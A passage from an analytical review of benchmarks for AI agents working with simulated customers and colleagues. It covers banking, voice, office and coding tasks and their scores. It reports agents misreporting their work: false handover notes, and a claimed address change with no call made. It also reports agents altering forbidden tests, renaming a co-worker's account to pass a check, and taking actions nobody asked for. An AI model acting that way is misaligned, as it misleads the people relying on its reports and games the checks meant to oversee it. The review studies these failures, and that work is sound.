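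Strict grading partly explains the 41%. An agent passes only if it makes every function call in the reference solution, with the same details and results, so an agent that makes the right booking through different calls fails. A smaller Gemma 4 model played the customer, which may have helped agents from the same family.

### Looking up the rules while the customer waits

In the retail, airline and telecom tasks, the agent starts with the whole policy document and a complete list of functions. The banking tasks in τ³-bench, described in detail in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), spread the rules over 698 documents about accounts, cards, fees and internal procedures. On average, each of the 97 banking tasks depends on about 19 documents and needs 9.5 function calls.

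The agent starts with 14 functions. Another 51 appear only in the documents, and the agent has to find a function there before it can call it. An agent that never finds the right procedure for closing an account may therefore be unable to close it.

The customer may also ask for the wrong action. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet wants to freeze a bank card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. The agent can work this out only by combining the customer's story, the account records and the bank's documents.

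Shi and colleagues script some of the customer's behaviour with conditional rules. For example, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer reveals that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. Task authors can also change the database during a conversation. This comes closer to change that is independent of the agent than anything in the earlier text tasks, but the script still responds to events in the conversation, and the bank's records don't change while the agent is thinking.

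Shi and colleagues varied how the agent found the documents, which shows how much of the difficulty came from searching. The table gives first-attempt success rates at release. "Command line" means the agent could search the documents as files on a computer.

| What the agent had | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact documents it needed | 32.7% | 39.7% |
| Command line | 25.5% | 24.7% |
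| Keyword search | 24.5% | 17.8% |

Having to search for documents lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by at least 15 points but GPT-5.2's by only about 7. Both failed most tasks even when given the right documents, so their main problem was applying the rules. Giving an agent all 698 documents at once did not help either, as the best score was then about 12%. With no documents, the average score was about 2%, which confirms that general knowledge of banking was not enough.

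Some failures occurred because agents guessed what the customer meant or trusted the customer too readily. When a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the question was about credit cards and did not ask which kind of account the customer meant. Shi and colleagues, who used a language model to explain and group the errors, attribute about 23% of failures to unwarranted assumptions and inefficient searching. In another task, the bank's system showed that a dispute was still under review, but the customer insisted that the bank had approved it and asked for the money. Many agents paid without checking. Excessive trust of this kind accounted for about 4% of failures.

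Banking has no version without a simulated customer, so these results don't measure how much conversation lowers scores, as the 18- and 25-point drops in telecom do. A documents-only task with a complete written request would make that comparison possible.

In the months after the benchmark's release, GPT-5.5 raised the best first-attempt success rate in Sierra's own tests from 25.5% to 37.4%. *τ-knowledge* reports that GPT-5.5 made about half as many searches per task as GPT-5.2. Its searches were more specific, and it searched again when the customer added something new, such as a medical emergency. Weaker agents tended to search once at the start and stick to their plan. Others took the right action but then added one the customer hadn't requested, such as filing a fraud dispute after ordering a replacement card.

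Sierra also reports that the rate of success in all four attempts more than doubled, from 9.3% to 20.6%. The improvement is real but smaller than these figures suggest. The 9.3% is for the agent with the best first-attempt rate at release, but Shi and colleagues found a rate of 13.4% for GPT-5.2 with a different search method. The newer agents could also choose among several search methods, which may account for some of the gain.

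The best agents now complete about half of the banking tasks, though they make almost no mistakes in telecom. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* reports scores of 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, 50.7% for Grok 4.6 and 50.5% for Muse Spark 1.3. With 97 tasks, the gap between first and third place is less than one task, so the order means little. Artificial Analysis ran these tests itself, and the rise from Sierra's 37.4% may partly reflect differences in set-up.

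### Customers on the telephone

τ-Voice takes 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks and has the customer telephone. The policies, functions and records are the same as in the text version, so differences in score should mostly reflect the move to speech. The agents are *full-duplex*, meaning that they can listen and speak at the same time, as people do on the phone.

A language model writes the caller's words, and a speech program reads them aloud in one of several voices. The simulation then adds background noise and the sound quality of a phone line. The caller and the agent exchange audio in slices of a fifth of a second, and both can speak during the same slice. The caller may interrupt, cough, say "mm-hmm", or talk to someone else in the room. The call continues while the agent thinks, whereas in text nothing happens until the agent has finished its turn. A caller who gets no answer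 can speak again after five seconds. This is a form of independent change, although it affects only the conversation and not the company's database.

Ray and colleagues tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on clean and realistic calls. Clean calls had American accents, no background noise and no interruptions. Realistic calls had varied accents, background noise, dropped audio and callers who interrupted. The table gives the best voice agent's score in each domain next to GPT-5's score in text.

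| Domain | GPT-5 in text | Best voice agent, clean | Best voice agent, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81% | 71% | 45% |
| Airline | 83% | 48% | 40% |
| Telecom | 90% | 58% | 40% |

Voice agents did much worse than GPT-5 did in text, even on clean calls. This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of speech, because GPT-5 could reason at length before replying and these voice agents had to answer quickly. GPT-4.1, a text model without that extra reasoning, averaged 54% over the three domains, close to the best voice agent's 51% on clean calls. The best average for a voice agent on realistic calls was 38%.

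Identifying the caller was the most common obstacle. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when the caller spelled them out, and they could do nothing else until they had identified the customer. Some failures would have been hard for the caller to notice. One agent told the customer it had updated the shipping address but had not called any function, so the parcel would have gone to the old address.

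To separate the causes, Ray and colleagues added one difficulty at a time to clean retail calls. Accents lowered the average score by 10 points, interruptions and other turn-taking by 7, and noise by 4. The effects varied widely between companies, with accents lowering the score of xAI's agent by 18 points and Google's by only 1. The accents came from synthetic voices, so these results are a reason to test with real speakers but can't establish how well any product serves them.

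Agents that completed more tasks also did not always converse better. OpenAI's agent replied fastest and responded whenever it needed to, but it also reacted to nearly every cough and "mm-hmm". xAI's agent had the highest overall success rate even though it interrupted callers in most of their turns. A company choosing a voice agent would need to consider both, since customers may give up on an agent that could have solved their problem.

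According to Sierra, the best score for a voice agent rose from 30% for an OpenAI model released in August 2025 to 67% for an xAI model released in April 2026. Most of the gain came with the xAI model, which can reason before it speaks. The best text models averaged 85% on the same tasks.

The simulated caller makes the agent's job easier in some respects. It reads a transcript of the agent's speech, so the agent is not penalized for unclear pronunciation, though reviewers could understand the agent in all 91 failed calls they checked. Ray and colleagues also describe the simulated caller as more patient than a real one, with a perfect memory. A real caller may hang up when asked to spell out an email address for the fourth time.

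## Communication with simulated colleagues

TheAgentCompany, SWE-CoWork and ORGWorld all place an agent among simulated colleagues, but they make very different demands on its ability to communicate. Unlike an agent serving a customer, who brings the request and usually stays until the conversation ends, an office worker who lacks information has to work out who has it. That person may be busy, have outdated information or be responsible for only part of the answer.

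### Six acts of workplace communication

Suppose an agent at a software firm has to add gift receipts to an online shop. The job may call for any of these acts:

- *Finding who knows*: several people on the staff list might deal with receipts, and the agent has to pick the one responsible.
- *Asking*: the agent puts a question that this person can answer, such as whether a gift receipt should hide the price.
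- *Following up*: if the colleague replies "ask me after lunch" or "that's for the legal team", the agent goes back later or writes to the legal team.
- *Reconciling conflicting answers*: an old design document shows the price on the receipt, but a recent chat message says to leave it off, so the agent has to find out which is right.
- *Delegating*: only the finance team may approve the tax wording, so the agent sends them a draft and makes sure they finish in time.
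- *Reporting truthfully*: the agent tells its manager which parts work, which don't, and which it hasn't tested.

A grader can check each act separately. It can compare the recipient of the first message with the person responsible, count the postponed questions that the agent never raised again, and compare the agent's final report with the records.

These checks are of little use if the agent can finish the task without the behavior being checked. If the instruction names the right person, the agent doesn't have to work out whom to ask, and if the fact is also in a shared folder, it doesn't have to ask at all. It only has to follow up if colleagues sometimes put off answering. A benchmark with dozens of simulated colleagues could therefore still test only whether the agent asks.

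Customer-service tasks involve some of the same kinds of communication. An agent in τ-bench has to ask questions, and an agent in the telecom tasks delegates when it gets a customer to switch on mobile data. But there is only one customer, who answers immediately, so the agent never has to choose whom to ask or keep track of an unanswered question while it does other work. The customer is also the authority on what they want, whereas two colleagues can give incompatible answers in good faith, and the agent may need a third person to tell it who has the final say.

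False reports also do a different kind of damage in an office. If an agent wrongly tells a team that a feature is finished, other people start building on it, whereas if it wrongly tells a customer that it has changed an address, one parcel goes to the wrong place. The 18 to 25 points that agents lost when they had to guide a telecom customer are therefore a poor estimate of what they would lose when working with colleagues.

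### Colleagues in TheAgentCompany

Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays all seventeen simulated colleagues in TheAgentCompany, whichever model is being tested. Xu et al. created them with Sotopia, a platform for simulating social interaction, and gave each a short profile with a name, role, responsibilities and projects. Li Ming, for example, is a 35-year-old project manager who coordinates work on the graph database. An agent with a question about that project's schedule should write to him rather than to Mark Johnson, the sales director.

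The agent messages its colleagues through RocketChat, either directly or in a channel. Xu and colleagues have a category of checkpoints for collaboration, which covers both getting information from a colleague and sharing output. An agent can therefore earn collaboration points without receiving a reply, for example by posting the project summary in the right channel.

In the tax-form task, the agent has to work out which questions the documents leave open and ask the finance director about them. It doesn't have to find out whom to ask, because the instruction gives the director's name, David Wong, and the channel to use, RocketChat. A language model grades this checkpoint because the questions can be worded in many acceptable ways.

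Only 41 of the 175 tasks involve simulated colleagues, although Xu et al.'s table has a "yes" in the interaction column. An agent that failed all 41 could still complete the other 134 and score 77%. The best agent's score of 30.3% is therefore weak evidence of whether it communicates well or badly. Xu et al. estimate that one interaction costs at most 2.4 cents, so cost does not explain why so few tasks include colleagues.

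The colleagues also rarely give an agent conflicting views to reconcile. *WorkWorlds* (2026), a benchmark whose designers build the company before they write the tasks, points out that the staff of TheAgentCompany do not hold the differing views that real employees do. TheAgentCompany also has no history of operations, and its records are reset for each task, so an agent can't learn in one task that a colleague's figures are unreliable and use that knowledge in a later one.

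Xu et al. describe two mistakes in dealing with colleagues that they think a human worker would seldom make. In one task, the agent asked a colleague called Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi from the frontend team. The agent treated the task as finished and never wrote to her.

Alex was also wrong about Chen Xinyi's job. She is the human resources manager, according to the firm's staff list. This doesn't excuse the agent, which had her name and needed only that. But if a task required choosing between two people by their jobs, a mistake like Alex's could send a competent agent to the wrong person.

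In the other case, the agent couldn't find the person it was supposed to question on RocketChat, so it changed another user's name to the one it was looking for. Xu and colleagues call this "deceiving oneself". A grading program would accept the message if it checked only the name on the conversation and not the underlying account. The agent could do this partly because the simulation let it rename a co-worker, which most firms would not let a new employee do.

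Xu and colleagues do not report how often either failure occurred, so these cases may not be typical of how the agents behaved.

### What low RocketChat scores show

Xu and colleagues also compared success rates across the company's four programs. Most models did badly on tasks that needed RocketChat, where all conversation with simulated colleagues takes place, or ownCloud, the file-sharing site. Xu and colleagues attributed the poor ownCloud results to the complicated pages of web-based office software. They concluded from the RocketChat results that language models still lack communication skills.

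The explanation Xu and colleagues gave for ownCloud could also apply to RocketChat, because the agents reached both through a browser. To ask David Wong anything, an agent had to open the chat site, find him, click on the message box and type. Xu and colleagues write that browsing was often the biggest obstacle in a task. A model able to write an excellent question could have failed because it never opened the right conversation.

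The scores for each program are even harder to interpret because a task's overall result counts towards every program the task requires. For example, the unfinished sprint-management task counts as a failure on RocketChat, although the agent's messages were among the parts that went well.

RocketChat is necessary for 79 tasks, but only 41 tasks involve simulated colleagues, so at least 38 of the RocketChat tasks involve no conversation. In those, an agent may have to post a result or read an old message, so failing them is not evidence of poor social skills.

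Researchers could get a clearer answer by comparing results for the 41 tasks with colleagues to those for the other 38, preferably after matching the tasks for difficulty. They could also give the agent a function that sends a message, so that it no longer had to use the website. TheMCPCompany, a later benchmark, replaces the browser with functions in this way. If agents with such a function still did worse when a colleague had to answer, communication would be a likely cause.

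Xu and colleagues may well have been right about the models of 2024 and early 2025, but their platform scores can't establish it. The agent's failure to follow up on the introduction is better evidence, though it is a single case. The agent stopped even though the browser had worked and Alex's answer was on the screen.

### Requirements scattered among 26 colleagues

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan et al., 2026), which the company TokenWave AI published in November, contains 101 development assignments, each in a different real software project. The projects cover 11 programming languages and 12 application areas. In every assignment, the agent joins an engineering organisation with 26 simulated colleagues. It can't easily avoid these colleagues, who have their own responsibilities and know only part of what it needs.

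The agent starts with a short handover text and has eight hours to finish. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, a German article on the benchmark (Cornelißen, 2026), reports that this text averages a little over 200 words and that the important requirements are spread among about six colleagues. The agent also has a project board, versioned documents, chat histories and old proposed code changes. It must find out what to build, build it, test it and write a handover note. The reference solutions add an average of almost 3,000 lines of code across 60 files.

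*На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes misleading documents, some of which set out decisions the firm has since rejected, while others contradict the developers' own chats. The colleagues, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, may redirect a question to someone else or put off answering it. The set-up covers every act in the gift-receipt example except delegating, which the agent has little need to do because it writes the code itself.

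Private tests check whether the code works. Most of the published results concern *fail-to-pass tests*, which fail on the original code and should pass once the new feature is added. To complete an assignment, an agent has to pass all of the assignment's tests without breaking anything that worked before. The table gives the results for the three best of the eleven models.

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
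|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

No other model completed more than one assignment. Part of the difference between the leaders and the rest was whether they messaged their colleagues at all. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent no messages, and it learned only about 2% of the requirements its colleagues held.

The best agents passed nearly two-thirds of the tests but finished fewer than 8% of the assignments. A low completion rate is expected when missing one requirement in a 3,000-line assignment means failure. The rate is also a fair measure of the work, since a firm can't release a feature that fails a third of its tests. But it doesn't show whether the agents failed to find out what to build or failed to build it.

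To separate these possibilities, Xuan and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving again but gave them all the requirements at the start, so the agents no longer had to find the right people, ask questions, wait for answers or resolve contradictions. Both models' pass rates on the fail-to-pass tests rose by about 16 percentage points, to almost 79% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model completed more assignments than before.

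Missing information therefore accounts for about 16 of the 37 points GPT-6 Astra lost. Some of those 16 may instead be due to the time spent asking questions, because an agent that doesn't have to question six people has longer to write code. GPT-6 Astra lost the other 21 points even with a complete specification, when it failed about a fifth of the tests and, as a result, nearly every assignment.

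Communication may still help models finish the job. The completion counts were eight and one, so small that chance could easily hide a modest improvement. Good communication may also matter more once models can reliably implement a full specification. For the models Xuan and colleagues tested, better questions would have produced better partial work but very few extra finished features.

### Questions, follow-ups and false reports

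Xuan and colleagues also traced individual requirements through Claude Opus 5.5's attempts, from the simulated colleague who knew them to the final test. The model was good at finding the right person to ask. On average, 93% of its first questions about a project-board item went to the person accountable for it. This figure covers only the items the model asked about, so it may not have asked about others at all.

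The agent obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it often failed to follow up. Cornelißen reports that colleagues asked it to wait 450 times, and in 153 of those cases, about a third, it never returned to the question. Antipov adds that several hours of working time were still left. This is the same failure as the forgotten introduction in TheAgentCompany, but here its frequency was measured.

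Among the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a particular requirement, 56% failed in the implementation even though the agent knew what to do, so at most 44% failed because the agent didn't know the requirement. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra avoided two-fifths of its losses when it had every requirement from the start. The two estimates come from different methods and different models, so their agreement makes it more likely that both are roughly right.

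The handover notes were unreliable. Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as complete, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. In one project, it declared the work finished although its own notes listed eight unsolved problems. Cornelißen also reports that agents altered or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that expressly forbade changes to existing tests. These changes would have made the tests less useful to a colleague who later ran them to check the work.

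The 31% is a rate of false reports, not necessarily lies, because an agent can wrongly believe that a feature works. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Gupta, 2026) provides some evidence that this mistake is common. Ten coding agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the previous one. The agents declared a request done once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed a mistake. When asked whether a piece of code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

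Many of the false reports in SWE-CoWork are thus probably honest mistakes by an agent that can't judge its own work. The false report on the project with eight unsolved problems is more troubling, because the agent had evidence against it in its notes. A benchmark could count such cases separately by comparing each claim in the report with what the agent had already seen. The distinction matters more to a developer deciding what to fix than to the manager, who has broken software in both cases.

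Gupta's experiment also suggests how much damage false reports do. The agents completed 95% of separate requests, but 51% when each request built on their own earlier work. After an undetected mistake, the next request failed about twice as often, and agents rarely found the mistake later. When someone outside told the agent that a request had failed and let it try one repair, completion of the linked requests rose to 59%. In an office, a reviewer or a colleague who tries the feature would give this feedback, and an agent that knows its limits could ask for it.

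The detailed analysis covers only Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the two models in the test with full requirements. Another language model, GPT-6 Astra, classified the agent's behaviour, and the researchers call the links they found between behaviour and results exploratory. The 31% is more reliable because it comes from running the tests.

### Subtasks that only colleagues can do

In SWE-CoWork, colleagues supply information and the agent does the work, but in *ORGWorld* (Wong, December 2026) colleagues also have their own work to do. The benchmark simulates 56 companies, each with a nine-hour workday, nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 colleagues. The agent handles routine responsibilities while advancing a project that involves several departments and includes subtasks only colleagues can complete.

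An agent in ORGWorld has to delegate. If another department must approve an order before it goes out, the agent needs that approval however well it can use the ordering system. It must ask early enough, give the colleague whatever they need, and notice when the result is ready so that the next step can begin. An agent guiding a telecom customer also depends on someone else to act, but it has only one customer and one problem, while the agent in ORGWorld has other work to do while it waits.

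New events during the day can change what is most urgent. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that these events can include additional tasks, and that the handbook has 29 documents. The agent must keep track of promises it has already made while taking on new work. None of the 2024 benchmarks in Xu and colleagues' table was designed mainly to test this.

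Programs check the business outcomes, the timing and whether the agent took any prohibited action. A workday counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and takes no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%). Thirteen of the 18 models solved less than 20%.

A low all-or-nothing score on a long task can hide a lot of correct work. If a workday consisted of 20 independent responsibilities, an agent that got each one right 92% of the time would get everything right on only about 19% of days. The thirteen weaker models may therefore have handled most of their duties correctly, but a firm would still have had to check every day's work.

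A solved workday is good evidence that the agent communicated well, because the project can't succeed unless colleagues finish their parts. On 39 days, Claude Fable 5.2 got everything it needed from colleagues in time. An unsolved day is much harder to interpret, because the agent may have neglected a colleague, mishandled a routine request or broken a rule in the handbook. A high score on TheAgentCompany would be weak evidence of good communication, since three-quarters of its tasks involve no colleagues.

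### Why the best scores differ so much

The best agent completed 7.9% of the assignments in SWE-CoWork and 69.6% of the workdays in ORGWorld, although both benchmarks require complete success. They came out less than three weeks apart, so general progress in AI probably explains little of the gap. The table lists the main differences between the benchmarks.

| | SWE-CoWork | ORGWorld |
|---|---|---|
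| Work | A large new feature in a software project | Routine duties and a project across departments |
| Time allowed | Eight hours | A simulated nine-hour workday |
| Colleagues | 26 | 15 |
| What colleagues contribute | Requirements | Completed subtasks |
| Best model | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Complete success | 7.9% | 69.6% |

Coding is probably the biggest reason SWE-CoWork's result is so far below ORGWorld's. GPT-6 Astra completed only eight assignments even when it had every requirement in advance, so the difficulty of writing and checking thousands of lines of code limited its score. Even with perfect communication in every attempt, its result would have stayed far below ORGWorld's. Business duties such as updating a record or sending a request are each much smaller, so an agent has fewer chances to make a mistake.

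An agent can also find out what the company expects more easily in ORGWorld than in SWE-CoWork. ORGWorld's handbook contains the procedures, and the agent can often check a record to see whether a change went through. In SWE-CoWork, the requirements are scattered and sometimes contradict each other, and the tests that decide the outcome are private. The 255 failed requirements in the handover notes suggest that an agent there may finish without any sign that it has missed something.

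The choice of models also matters. Claude Fable 5.2, which came first in ORGWorld, is stronger than Claude Opus 5.5, which came second in SWE-CoWork. Below the top few places, the results look more alike. Nine of eleven models completed at most one assignment in SWE-CoWork, and thirteen of eighteen solved fewer than a fifth of the workdays in ORGWorld. Running Claude Fable 5.2 on both benchmarks would show how much of the gap comes from the model.

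None of these explanations involves a difference in social skill, and the scores aren't evidence of one. Agents may still be better at delegating than at asking questions. To find out, researchers would need to vary the communication while keeping the work the same, as Xuan and colleagues did by supplying the requirements. The equivalent for ORGWorld would be a version in which the agent could carry out the colleagues' subtasks itself. The difference in scores between the two versions would measure how much depending on colleagues hurts the agent's performance.

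### Work among several parties

In US healthcare, a hospital asks an insurer to approve a treatment, the insurer checks the request against its own rules, and the patient waits for the result. Unlike colleagues working on the same project, these parties may want different outcomes. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 tasks based on this kind of administration. It gives the agent 20 simulated healthcare apps and a handbook of 1,290 documents.

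A single task can require the agent to play several roles, such as the nurse who first reviews a request and the physician who then decides on it. Once the agent hands a case on, it can't correct it, so a careless note in one role leaves the next with faulty information. Some steps are conversations, such as a *peer-to-peer review*, in which the hospital's side and the insurer's side discuss a disputed request. The agent has to record what it learns from these conversations in the case file.

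The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, completed 28.0% of the tasks. When Chen and colleagues ran whole requests through both the hospital and the insurer, the agents that had been best at preparing requests completed none. This fits with errors building up as a case passes between parties. The tasks also require agents to apply a large body of medical and insurance policy, so conversation is only one possible cause of failure.

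Care management is the part of the benchmark in which the agent contacts patients, but the agent also has to carry out assessments and write a care plan. GPT-5.5 completed 1.3% of these tasks, compared with about 30% in each of the other two parts, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 24.0% of the care management tasks. The overall figures don't show whether GPT-5.5 scored low because it spoke badly to patients or because it wrote poor plans.

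Chen and colleagues compare χ-Bench with 29 other benchmarks and give both τ-bench and TheAgentCompany full marks for "multilateral" interaction. They define the term to cover any task with steps that are multi-turn conversations, so a single customer is enough, although the word suggests three or more parties. This column would mislead a reader who wants to know whether an agent can handle competing demands from several people, much as the "Requires Interaction" column would.

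*CooperBench*, a set of 600 programming tasks, tests two agents together instead of giving one agent simulated colleagues. Each agent adds a feature to the same software, and the features may clash if the agents don't coordinate. Because both agents are under test, a good one can score badly because of a poor partner. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same model play the simulated colleagues in every test, but an agent's score then depends on how well that model plays a co-worker.

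## Mail, chat and files when nobody replies

Many office benchmarks include mail and chat, but nobody answers the agent's messages. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to email Sarah about a catch-up if the two haven't met in the past week. The agent checks the calendar, finds that they last met eight days ago, and sends the email, which ends the task. In a real office, Sarah might reply that she is away until Thursday, and the agent would still have to arrange the meeting.

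WorkBench uses *stored messages*. The agent reads mail that existed before the test began, and anything it sends goes into a database for a grader to check. SWE-CoWork has *live exchange*, in which a simulated colleague reads the agent's message and replies based on its content. A benchmark can have a working mail program and a full inbox without live exchange.

Stored messages are enough to test several parts of office communication:

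- *Recipient*: the agent sends the message to the right Fatima, at her real address.
- *Content*: the message contains the right figures, or the exact text the user dictated.
- *Timing*: the agent books the meeting for a slot that is free.
- *Finding the request*: the agent notices that an email from last Tuesday asks its user for a report.

Benchmarks in which nobody replies can't test clarification, because questions go unanswered, or following up, because no colleague ever postpones an answer. In SWE-CoWork, Claude Opus 5.5 failed to return to postponed questions, a fault that WorkBench could not detect. These benchmarks also can't test negotiation, which needs another party who can refuse or make a counter-offer. Other faults matter mainly when someone is relying on the agent, such as the broken commitments that *CooperBench* reports between pairs of coding agents.

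Stored messages make a test cheaper and easier to repeat. They also remove the risk that a simulated person's mistake will spoil an attempt, as sometimes happened in Sierra's telecom tasks.

### WorkBench in 2024 and 2026

WorkBench's five databases hold 300 calendar events, 500 emails, 500 website visits, 200 customer records and 300 project tasks. The agent can read and change them with 26 functions. Styles and colleagues wrote 69 task templates and generated ten tasks from each, for a total of 690.

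In one of WorkBench's harder tasks, the agent must check whether page views fell by more than 10% in the past week. If they did, it books a half-hour meeting with Sam at the earliest free time tomorrow. Otherwise, it emails Sam a sentence the user dictated. The agent has to use three databases, but it doesn't have to write anything of its own. Fixed wording suits WorkBench's grading, which checks the final state of all five databases, but it means the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can compose the messages it sends.

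Styles and colleagues also counted *side effects*, attempts that changed the databases in a way that didn't match the correct outcome. GPT-4, the best model in 2024, completed 43% of tasks and caused side effects on 26%. When a user asked it to forward some emails to Fatima, it sent them to fatima@example.com, an address it had made up instead of looking up the real one.

The most common failure was that GPT-4 left out a keyword the harness needed to recognise a tool call, so nothing happened. Letting it retry in those cases raised its score to 49%.

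In 122 of the 690 tasks, the correct outcome is no change, for example because the user wants to cancel meetings on a day that has none. An agent that did nothing would complete about 18% of tasks. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, scored 16% in 2024. It completed 77% of the tasks that needed no action and 2% of the others, so its score barely measured its ability to do office work.

In June 2026, Styles and Miller ran 24 models on a corrected version of WorkBench (*WorkBench Revisited*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of tasks, with side effects on 1.9%. That is a large improvement, but the benchmark had changed as well as the models.

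The new harness uses the function-calling format that model providers now support, which removes the missing-keyword failures. Styles and Miller also corrected the answer key and some of the instructions. One task had told the agent to push a meeting back two hours, to end at 6:30 pm, although the agent's instructions said no meeting could end after 6 pm. A model that correctly refused was marked wrong. In ten email tasks, agents that faithfully copied the dictated text failed because of how the tasks displayed line breaks.

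GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one, with retries allowed on both. Starting the two-year comparison from 57% is therefore fairer, and it reduces the rise from 55 points to about 41.

Memorisation may account for some of the remaining rise. The tasks and answers have been on GitHub since 2024, and there is no hidden set for comparison. Styles and Miller say they cannot cleanly separate better ability from memorisation, and they advise readers to treat the results as an upper bound on real progress. Exposure to the tasks doesn't guarantee a high score, since GPT-5.1 completed only 60.0%, slightly less than the much older GPT-4 Turbo, but exposure could still have helped the highest-scoring models.

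Only failed attempts can have side effects, so an agent that completes 97.7% of tasks can have them on at most 2.3%. Claude Fable 5's percentages correspond to 16 failed tasks, 13 of them with side effects. That is about four-fifths of its failures, compared with under half of GPT-4's. For this model, Styles and Miller's own figures contradict their statement that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways. A firm using Claude Fable 5 would see far fewer failures than with GPT-4 but couldn't assume that the remaining ones were harmless.

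"Harmful" also covers very different mistakes. GPT-4 had side effects on 54% of the website analytics tasks but only 6% of the email tasks. The side effects in analytics were often charts plotted for the wrong period. Under the old answer key, some correct charts also counted as wrong because they ended a day later than expected, so GPT-4's 26% probably includes some attempts that did no harm.

A short question could have prevented some of the mistakes in the 2026 runs. One user wanted a meeting with Dmitri if he had any overdue tasks. Dmitri had two unfinished tasks due that day, and the model counted them as overdue and booked the meeting. A human assistant might have asked whether tasks due that day counted. In another case, the calendar search returned five events, the most it can return at once, and the model treated them as the full list.

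### More functions, fewer messages

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a mailbox with more features, including folders, filters, contacts, to-do lists and automatic holiday replies. It has 46 functions and 206 tasks, but the mailbox holds only 65 messages, compared with 500 in WorkBench. Microsoft researchers invented the messages, borrowing themes and names from the public email archive of Enron, the collapsed energy company. The agent works for Vince Kaminski, Enron's head of research, on a Monday in October 2001.

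In one task, the agent must create a folder called Projects with three subfolders, then move every email that mentions a project into the matching one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in ten calls. It created the parent folder, used the identifier it got back to create the subfolders, searched for each project name, and moved the matching emails.

Another task requires the agent to sort the inbox in a fixed order: automated messages first, then important ones, then anything else unread. The order matters because some automated messages are also marked important. In the recorded attempt, the agent made 29 calls, created the same three folders twice, and ran out of steps. The simulation may have contributed, because its message lists don't consistently show moves the agent has already made. An agent checking its work could conclude that the messages hadn't moved.

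A program and a model judge each contribute half of the score on most tasks. An agent passes if it gets at least half of the total and meets every requirement marked critical. Singh and colleagues ran eight model configurations once each in May 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best, passing 33.5% of tasks, and GPT-5 was last with 20.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely had trouble operating the mailbox, since 99.7% of its function calls ran without an error. It passed eight of the nine folder tasks but only two of the twelve that involved changing the calendar.

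These scores are hard to interpret because the benchmark has many faults. Nineteen tasks involve project boards, but the agent had no functions for using them. Thirty tasks name a user other than Kaminski, but the agent still got Kaminski's mailbox. One check was meant to look for a percentage in the answer but looked for a piece of programming notation instead, so it rejected an answer that contained "100.0%".

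Singh and colleagues recalculated the results without 54 tasks that had missing functions or the wrong user. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate fell to 28.3%, because it had passed 48.1% of the removed tasks. An agent should do worse on tasks it lacks the means to complete, so lenient grading probably explains the higher pass rate on the removed tasks. A model judge alone graded 43% of them, compared with 13% of the rest. The benchmark therefore seems too strict in some places and too lenient in others.

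GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of WorkBench, while a configuration labelled GPT-5.5 passed 27.7% of EmailBench. EmailBench's tasks are probably harder, but nobody can say how much of the gap that explains until the benchmark's faults are fixed. Singh and colleagues also couldn't confirm which public models their labels referred to.

Only 2 of EmailBench's 258 programmed checks concern messages the agent sends to other people. The agent also can't ask its user anything, because the harness treats any reply without a function call as the final answer. If Kaminski's request was ambiguous and the agent asked which meeting he meant, the attempt would end. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each failed 71 tasks without calling a function. Some of those replies may have been sensible questions, but Singh and colleagues did not classify them.

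### Finding out what the user owes

WorkBench and EmailBench give the agent explicit tasks. Office workers often have to find theirs in an inbox that mixes new requests with ones they have already dealt with and ones meant for somebody else. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoBuddy-Bench to test whether agents can do this. The benchmark simulates six months in an organisation, including its mail, chat, calendars, files and business systems. The agent gets one employee's workspace on one date and no instruction about any particular task. The 120 tasks belong to 44 employees.

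The test has two stages. In the first, the agent can only read. It lists the tasks it thinks its user still owes, and a program accepts a listed task as real if the agent cites the message that requested it. *Recall* is the share of the real tasks the agent found. *Precision* is the share of its proposed tasks that were real, leaving out old requests it correctly listed as finished.

In the second stage, the agent carries out each real task it found, in a new session with permission to make changes. A program compares the workspace before and after. Work in business systems passes or fails, while documents can earn partial credit. The end-to-end score is the average over all the tasks, with zero for any that the agent never found, so it is roughly

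end-to-end score ≈ recall × execution score

For Claude Opus 5.5, this gives 0.947 × 0.739, or about 0.70. The 17 models scored from 0.23 to 0.70. The table shows the scores of five models, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Execution | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.905 | 0.947 | 0.739 | 0.698 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.947 | 0.970 | 0.676 | 0.654 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.605 | 0.941 | 0.676 | 0.635 |
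| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.904 | 0.989 | 0.548 | 0.541 |
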